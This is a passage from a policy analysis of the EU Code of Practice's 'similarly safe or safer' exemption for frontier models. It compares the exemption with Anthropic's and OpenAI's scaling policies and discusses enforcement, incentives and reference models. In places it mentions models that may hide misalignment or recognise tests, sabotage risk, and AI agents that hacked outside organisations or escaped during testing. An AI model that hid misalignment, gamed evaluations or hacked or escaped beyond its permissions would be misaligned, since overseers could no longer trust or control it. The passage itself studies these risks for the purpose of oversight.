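| The Code, Appendix 2.2 | One safe reference model | A more than minor capability gain, a materially different risk scenario, or other grounds to expect materially higher risk | External evaluation and the other duties that the status would have waived |
| Anthropic, 2025 | The last fully tested model | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of further training and elicitation | A complete set of capability tests |
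| Anthropic, 2026 | All models whose risks it has publicly analysed | A significant capability gain | A separate public risk analysis |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Fixed risk tiers | Results suggesting a new tier | A review of further evidence, such as expert testing |

Anthropic's current trigger for public models depends only on capability. A new model that was no more capable than its predecessor but more likely to deceive its users would not trigger a separate analysis, though it would fail point (3) of Appendix 2.2. Anthropic's trigger for internal models is broader and refers to the risks themselves.

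The policy also covers fewer risks than the Code. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not cyber offence or harmful manipulation. Anthropic deliberately focuses the policy on the catastrophic risks it considers most important and addresses legal duties in separate documents, such as the Frontier Compliance Framework it published for California's law. The main text of the scaling policy does not use the term "similarly safe or safer", but this is weak evidence about whether Anthropic relies on the rule in the EU.

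A model can be on sale for months before a Risk Report covers it. Suppose one report covers models available on 1 March and is published on 31 March, and the next is published on 30 September. A model released on 2 March would first appear in the September report, almost seven months later, unless Anthropic decides that it is significantly more capable. At Epoch AI's rate, the frontier would advance by about 8 points in that time. The public would still have the system card, the document on capabilities and safety tests that Anthropic publishes with a new model. A system card can contain the kind of risk analysis that counts under the policy.

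Because of that last detail, every release can raise the level that the next one has to exceed, if Anthropic analyses the relevant risks in each system card. A developer could then release a series like the four Claude Opus models of 2026, consider none of the steps significant and never publish a separate analysis, despite the total gain across the series. The regular Risk Reports limit this problem because they cover every public model, whether or not it is much better than the last.

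Anthropic also allows for what it calls marginal risk analysis, in which it argues that its own systems add relatively little risk given the risk that other developers' systems already pose. This is a much weaker basis for a release than similarity to a safe reference model, because a dangerous model adds little risk if its rivals are just as dangerous. Anthropic accepts that it must disclose when it relies on this argument. If the industry's overall risk is high and the argument plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Under the Code, a developer must still judge whether its own model's risks are acceptable, even if a rival's model is equally risky.

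### Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4, while the fourfold-compute and six-month triggers in its policy still applied. It judged that the new model met neither trigger, so the policy required no further dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic ran automated tests anyway and kept the same level of safeguards.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, the score rose from 72.5% to 74.5%. If the two results are independent, the 95% upper bound on the true gain is about 6.6 points. A developer that had set a limit of 2 points on the gain could not have used these scores to show that the model was within it, though comparing the two models task by task would have reduced the uncertainty.

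Opus 4 was on sale before the Code was published, so it could have been the reference model. Opus 4.1 would then have needed the allowance for minor increases, because it scored higher on a programming benchmark. That benchmark alone cannot settle whether the allowance applies. To show that the gain did not materially increase the risk of a cyberattack, for example, Anthropic would also have had to use a hacking benchmark. Under the Commission's guidelines, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were probably two versions of one model, and it is unresolved whether the Code allows a comparison between such versions.

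Under Anthropic's policy, a model's small gain over its predecessor was a reason not to repeat the tests, whereas the Code requires the developer to show that the gain is immaterial before dropping any part of the assessment.

### Claude Opus 4.6

A comparison led Anthropic to do more work on Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026. Anthropic had to decide whether the model could fully automate entry-level AI research. If the model reached that threshold, Anthropic's policy required a detailed case that the risks from misalignment were under control. Anthropic concluded that the model could not, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

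When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that one. It published the report on Opus 4.6 five days after the model's release.

Opus 4.6 would have been a poor candidate for similarly safe status with Opus 4.5 as the reference model. METR estimated its time horizon at more than double that of Opus 4.5, but the estimate was so uncertain that a developer wanting to do less work could have called the two models statistically indistinguishable. Anthropic instead treated Opus 4.6 as covered by its promise.

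This kind of trigger is useful when a threshold is hard to measure, because it is often easier to tell that one model is better than another than to tell whether either can do a researcher's job. But if each release is only slightly better than Opus 4.5, the developer still needs a rule for deciding when a model is "clearly exceeding" it. Because the promise uses a fixed model for comparison, small gains across releases at least add up.

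### The August 2026 Risk Report

Under its current policy, Anthropic analyses similar models together to avoid repetition, and must justify the grouping. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a chapter of roughly 70 pages on misalignment. The chapter deals mainly with Mythos 5 and a model called "Model 2", and covers Anthropic's other models in a separate section of about a page.

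A short section on the other models is reasonable if they are clearly weaker and have similar safeguards, since the arguments about a stronger model will mostly apply to them too. Such a section would not by itself establish "similarly safe" status under the Code, because an argument about the models as a group may not hold for one that is unusually good at something dangerous.

The report also relies more directly on experience with earlier models. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have severe, hidden misalignment, in part because its previous models have given it no reason to expect this. It supports this argument with three others, based on experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the models in question, and its assessment of their alignment.

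Past experience is weaker evidence for a new model that is much larger or trained differently. The limitations Anthropic lists for its analysis include that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, and that its models might recognise tests more often than it believes. Either would undermine a claim that a new model is similarly safe with respect to loss of control. A developer making that claim under point (3) should therefore test the new model's alignment directly, as Anthropic did.

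### Weak elicitation in earlier assessments

A full assessment is a reliable reference only if its tests are sound. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in 2024, it found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or generate several answers and keep the best one. Anthropic thought there was a low risk that it had substantially underestimated its models, and it began to track such gaps.

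In one area of risk, Anthropic also did not design its tests to show that the model was far enough below the danger level. Its policy had called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic had no method for forecasting capabilities with confidence, so it relied on rough predictions, which it considered acceptable while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale.

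Neither gap led Anthropic to reverse a decision, and its version history describes no model that it first judged no riskier than an earlier one and then reclassified after fuller testing. But the review shows that a developer can complete the assessment its policy requires and still miss simple ways to raise a model's score. Before comparing a candidate with a model assessed this way, the developer should therefore retest both with the same up-to-date methods instead of relying on the old scores.

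Later evidence can also change a judgement without a new capability test, as it did when Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

### Criticism of developers' discretion

Under each of these policies, the developer decides whether a new model is different enough to need more work. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve its Risk Reports.

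*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that safety claims depend on decisions that developers do not have to disclose as decisions, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

For signatories, the objection applies more strongly to the public than to the AI Office. Measure 10.1 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* requires them to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and show these to the AI Office on request. A decision to stop testing because a candidate looked similar to its reference would surely count as one. However, the AI Office has to request this information, and the developer does not have to collect it in one place until then.

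Comparing claims from different developers is harder still. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk differ between companies. These differences would make it hard for a developer to use a rival's published results as its reference, and for the AI Office to tell whether two developers mean the same thing by "no material increase". The paper also finds that evaluations have concentrated on ordinary public releases and have covered trusted access programmes less consistently. In these programmes, selected users may get a version with fewer safeguards. An assessment that covered only the reference model's public version is poor evidence about a candidate sold through such a programme.

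Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its Risk Reports but rarely requires it. A review is mandatory if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits important information. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the first condition a very high bar. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research has roughly doubled the pace of progress. The Trust can also request a review at any time. In either case, the reviewers examine Anthropic's reasoning and need not test the model, whereas external evaluators under the Code do test it.

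Developers can also change their own rules. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026, although many of the changes were minor. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the February rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic defends the rewrite by arguing that risk depends on the whole industry, and that if one careful company stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It also says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

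These are reasonable grounds for flexibility in a voluntary policy, but weaker grounds for reducing assessment under the Code. A developer that cannot specify which tests would reveal a dangerous gain will also find it hard to show that a quick benchmark has ruled one out.

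## How the claim is checked, and how the status is lost

A provider does not need outside approval of a similarity claim before releasing the model. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Code lets providers choose the measures they consider appropriate and requires them to justify the choice. The AI Office therefore usually examines a claim only after release, starting with the Model Report.

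### What the developer must justify

Measure 7.3(1)(h) requires the Model Report to justify the claim against both sets of criteria in Appendix 2. Measure 7.4 also requires a reason for not using an external evaluator, but this adds little because similarity is one of the two permitted reasons, so the developer can refer to its answer under Measure 7.3.

The Code does not specify how detailed the justification must be. The AI Office could check it only if the developer stated, for each risk on which it claims the status, the exact versions it compared, the benchmarks and number of questions, the largest gain it treats as immaterial, the safety margin and every known change between the two models.

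Other parts of the report help to test the claim. The developer must describe how it elicited the model's abilities and scored the answers, which may reveal a weak test. It must also supply five random samples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can request more. Under Measure 7.2, the developer must list the foreseeable conditions in which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. If those reasons rest partly on the reference model, the list should include the loss of that model's standing as a reference.

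The AI Office might not receive the case for similarity until customers have been using the model for three weeks. A developer can delay its full report by 15 business days, and its interim report need not contain the material in Measure 7.3.

### What the AI Office can do

WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, lists the AI Office's main enforcement powers, and the table shows how each could apply to a doubtful claim.

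| Article of the AI Act | Power | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Obtain all the benchmark results, including any missing from the Model Report |
| 92 | Evaluate the model and obtain access to it | Repeat the comparison with better elicitation |
| 93 | Require measures, including restriction, withdrawal or recall | Require stronger safeguards, or restrict sales if the risk is serious |
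| 101 | Impose fines | Penalise a negligent assessment or a misleading answer |

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model on only two grounds. It can check compliance if the information it has gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. The Office will therefore normally request information about a doubtful claim before it evaluates the model.

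The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the Code is voluntary, so misapplying Appendix 2 does not in itself breach the Act. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to find that the developer intentionally or negligently failed to meet its duties under Article 55, or that it gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request.

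Recall is the most drastic measure. In September 2026, a Commission spokesman publicly raised it as an option "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A faulty comparison would hardly justify a recall if the model's risks turned out to be acceptable.

### Enforcement so far

The first information requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). They cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, according to the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, quoted in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The answers on external evaluation could show the AI Office how often providers do not use outside testers and why, although the similarly safe or safer rule is not on Virkkunen's list.

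*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, because it exempts research. The Code, however, requires Signatories to take account of serious incidents and near misses involving similar models, with no exception for those that happen in tests.

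Uuk reports that the Commission sent the two companies further questions in November, including how they had changed their risk assessments since the incidents. The open letter in the same newsletter called for evaluations, market removal and fines to follow the information requests, which suggests that the AI Office had not yet taken those steps.

The AI Office has limited staff for this work. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it had 125 employees in late 2025, spread across six units. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that would use the new powers had 36 people. Three days later, McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. It is unclear whether these figures overlap.

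The chairs who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone, according to their statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

The AI Office has difficulty recruiting because it pays too little. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for its senior technical roles at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 at METR. They also found it unclear where the office would get the computing power to evaluate frontier models. This matters less for checking point (2) of Appendix 2.2, because light-weight benchmarks need little computing power, but checking whether those benchmarks missed something would take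 far more.

### Guidance on the rule

The ninth recital requires Signatories to interpret the chapter in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act. The AI Office could therefore clarify much of the "similarly safe or safer" rule without amending the Code. The chairs recommended that it publish guidance continually.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines do not specify how large a gain can be and still count as immaterial, whether a developer can compare two versions of one model, or whether a model that skipped external evaluation can become a reference model. Until guidance covers these points, a developer can choose the reading that suits it and defend that choice in the Model Report.

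### The incentive to claim too much

The concern about incentives does not depend on developers acting in bad faith. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer decides whether its own model qualifies.
2. If the model qualifies, the developer saves time and money and faces less outside scrutiny.
3. People check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones.
4. The same status removes external evaluation, outside access and the public summary, through which outsiders could notice a mistake.
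5. Mistakes in the developer's favour will therefore be more common than mistakes against it, and will last longer.

The Code's text supports the premises about who decides and what the developer saves. It mostly supports the premise about outsiders, although the AI Office still receives the full Model Report. The premise about human judgement is less certain, because a company with an independent safety team may check a pass as carefully as a failure.

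But its effect could be large. Suppose developers test 100 candidates, of which 20 are materially riskier than their reference models. The test is wrong for 10% of the riskier candidates and 10% of the others, and errors on a retest are independent of errors on the first test.

| How developers check the results | Riskier models that pass | Other models that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One test for each model | 2 | 8 |
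| Retest only the failures, and accept a pass | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Retest only the passes, and require a second pass | 0.2 | 15.2 |

Retesting a model that fails is reasonable in any single case, because most models that pass on the retest should have passed the first time. But retesting also nearly doubles the number of risky models that pass.

### What holds developers back

The possibility of a fine gives developers a reason to be careful. For a company concerned only with money, it deters a false claim if:

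*p* × *L* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance that the AI Office detects and penalises the false claim, *L* is the resulting loss and *G* is what the developer gains by making the claim. If avoiding external evaluation saves €3 million and the chance of a penalty is 10%, the loss must exceed €30 million. That is well within the maximum fine for a company with a €10 billion turnover, but twice the maximum for a company with a turnover below €500 million, though the smaller company would also risk its reputation and market access.

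Fines do less to prevent honest mistakes. A developer that believes its candidate model is no riskier does not expect a penalty, so a larger fine may not make it check more carefully. The duty to interpret the Code by its purpose gives the AI Office a good argument against a claim that satisfies only the letter of Appendix 2, but the Office can use that argument only after someone has examined the claim.

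Incident reports do not depend on whether the developer compared the models correctly. They must eventually include a root cause analysis, which could expose a bad comparison. But for a rare harm such as a biological attack, the first report could come after the catastrophe.

Employees may know much sooner, for instance because they saw a benchmark result that the company left out. According to McNeil, the Commission has launched a confidential whistleblower tool, as the Code's chairs had recommended. But Soder and Prović (2025) warn in *From Code to Compliance* that the EU's whistleblower directive probably does not protect employees outside the EU, such as in the United States. Mätzler notes that businesses that build products on a model have their own reporting channel. These businesses may notice that a supposedly similar model can do much more than its predecessor.

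### If the reference model loses its standing

A reference model that qualified by its release date cannot lose that date. It is more likely to lose its standing because new evidence gives reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. Under Appendix 2.2, the developer then has six months to do one of two things for each candidate that relied on the model:

- find another safe reference model to which the candidate is similarly safe or safer; or
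- treat the candidate as subject to the whole Code, and complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped or reduced.

Suppose a developer fully assesses model R and then releases models A, B and C, claiming that each is similar to R for cyber offence.

| Date | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | R goes on sale after a full assessment |
| March, May and July 2027 | A, B and C go on sale without external evaluation for cyber offence |
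| 1 September 2027 | The developer learns that R was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach |
| 6 September 2027 | Deadline for the initial incident report |
| 20 September 2027 | The developer finds that its tests had missed a dangerous hacking ability, and R loses its standing for cyber offence |
| 4 October 2027 | Deadline for a follow-up report, if the incident is unresolved |
| 20 March 2028 | Deadline to find new references or complete the omitted work |

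Model A is small and scores well below R, so the developer may be able to compare it with an older, weaker model. B and C are nearly as capable as R. If R's capability caused the breach, any other model capable enough to be their reference is also suspect, and the developer will have to bring in external evaluators. If a faulty filter found only in R caused it, another model as capable as R might still be a sound reference.

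Six months is enough time for an external evaluation, since a public call for evaluators lasting 20 business days and another 20 business days of testing take about eight weeks. But if the developer uses all six months, B will have been on sale for about ten months before external evaluators finish testing it for cyber offence. If the developer releases a new model every eight weeks, it will also launch about three more during the six months, and none of them can use R as a reference for that risk.

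The Code does not define when the six months start. The developer could count from 20 September, when it reached its conclusion. The AI Office might count from 1 September if the breach already gave reasonable grounds to consider R's risks unacceptable.

The developer's other duties also continue during the grace period. Measure 7.6 lists a serious incident involving a similar model among the possible grounds for updating a Model Report, and under the glossary a reference model and its candidates count as similar. If the breach materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risks of A, B or C, the developer must repeat the full assessment and update that model's report within a reasonable time. If a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the developer cannot wait until March to act, because Measure 4.2 requires it to add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model as necessary.

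It is less clear whether an assessment repeated in, say, November must include external evaluators. The better reading is that it should if they are available, because the six months are there to give the developer time to arrange omitted work. The developer could argue, however, that the exemption lasts for the full six months.

### If the candidate itself stops qualifying

The six-month rule applies only when a reference model loses its status. A candidate can also stop qualifying while its reference model keeps that status, for example because the developer gives the candidate new tools or someone discovers an ability that the benchmarks missed. In that case, the developer has to work out its duties from the rest of the Code.

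| What happens | Six-month rule | Duty to update the Model Report under Measure 7.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer adds a tool that materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk | Does not apply | Full assessment and updated report before customers receive the tool |
| Researchers find an ability that materially undermines those reasons | Does not apply | Full assessment and updated report within a reasonable time |
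| New tests show that the candidate is more capable than its reference, but its risk is still clearly acceptable | Does not apply | Possibly no immediate update |

When an update is due, the developer must include external evaluators in the repeated assessment of any risk on which the candidate no longer qualifies as similarly safe or safer, unless it searches for evaluators and finds none. A developer that adds a tool may therefore get no grace period.

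The last row of the table shows a gap. Suppose the reference and the candidate both scored 40 on a hacking test, and the next risk tier begins at 80. Better elicitation later raises the candidate's score to 60 but leaves the reference at 40. The candidate is no longer similarly safe, but it is still well below the next tier. The provider should now have to give outside evaluators access and publish a summary where necessary, because its exemptions from those duties depend on the candidate's status. But Appendix 3.5 requires external evaluation as part of a full assessment, and there may be no new full assessment if the reasons for accepting the risk still hold.

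For one of the developer's most capable models, the next six-monthly update would supply the omitted work. A less capable model does not need those updates and might never have an external evaluation. The AI Office could object that Measure 7.6 also lists evidence that an assessment was "materially inaccurate" among the grounds for an update, and a mistaken finding of similarity could well be such evidence. The simplest fix would be to clarify that the developer has at most six months to complete the omitted work in this case too.

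### Tighter checks and their costs

Several proposals for enforcing the Code would also help with similarity claims. The open letter summarised by Uuk calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' evaluation results. The Code's chairs suggested reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A two-year schedule would put the first review in mid-2027. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to supervise AI agents and intervene when necessary. This is also a reason to check similarity claims between reviews.

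A default numerical limit on capability gains, such as 2 percentage points, would make claims easier to compare. The main drawback is that comparing two nearly equal models would require a large number of questions. A single limit would also work poorly for some benchmarks, and developers might treat any gain below it as automatically safe. The AI Office could reduce these problems by allowing a different limit if the developer justifies it before testing.

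With spot checks, there would be no need to examine every claim. Soder and Prović estimated that about 33 models exceeded the systemic-risk threshold in mid-2025. If each claimed the status for all four specified risks, there would be 132 claims. If three people spent 20 business days on each claim, checking them all would take 7,920 working days, or a year's work for about 36 people, which would occupy the entire unit Stan describes. Checking a random 10% of the claims would take about four people.

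Even this small sample could affect developers' behavior. A developer that makes 20 claims a year would have about an 88% chance of being checked at least once, assuming the AI Office selects each claim independently. The main legal difficulty is that random selection may not by itself justify an evaluation under Article 92. The AI Office could start by requesting the full results and further random samples, and evaluate the model only if the answers were insufficient.

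Public notice of claims would be the least burdensome option. A developer could publish the names of the candidate and reference models and the risks for which it claims the status. Researchers would then know which models had gone without mandatory external evaluation and could test those available to the public. But the notice might attract attackers looking for a poorly tested model, and a developer might not want to reveal that it had used an unreleased model as the reference. Developers could publish notices voluntarily at any time, but making them compulsory would probably require amending the Code, because Measure 10.2 currently exempts these models from its publication requirement.
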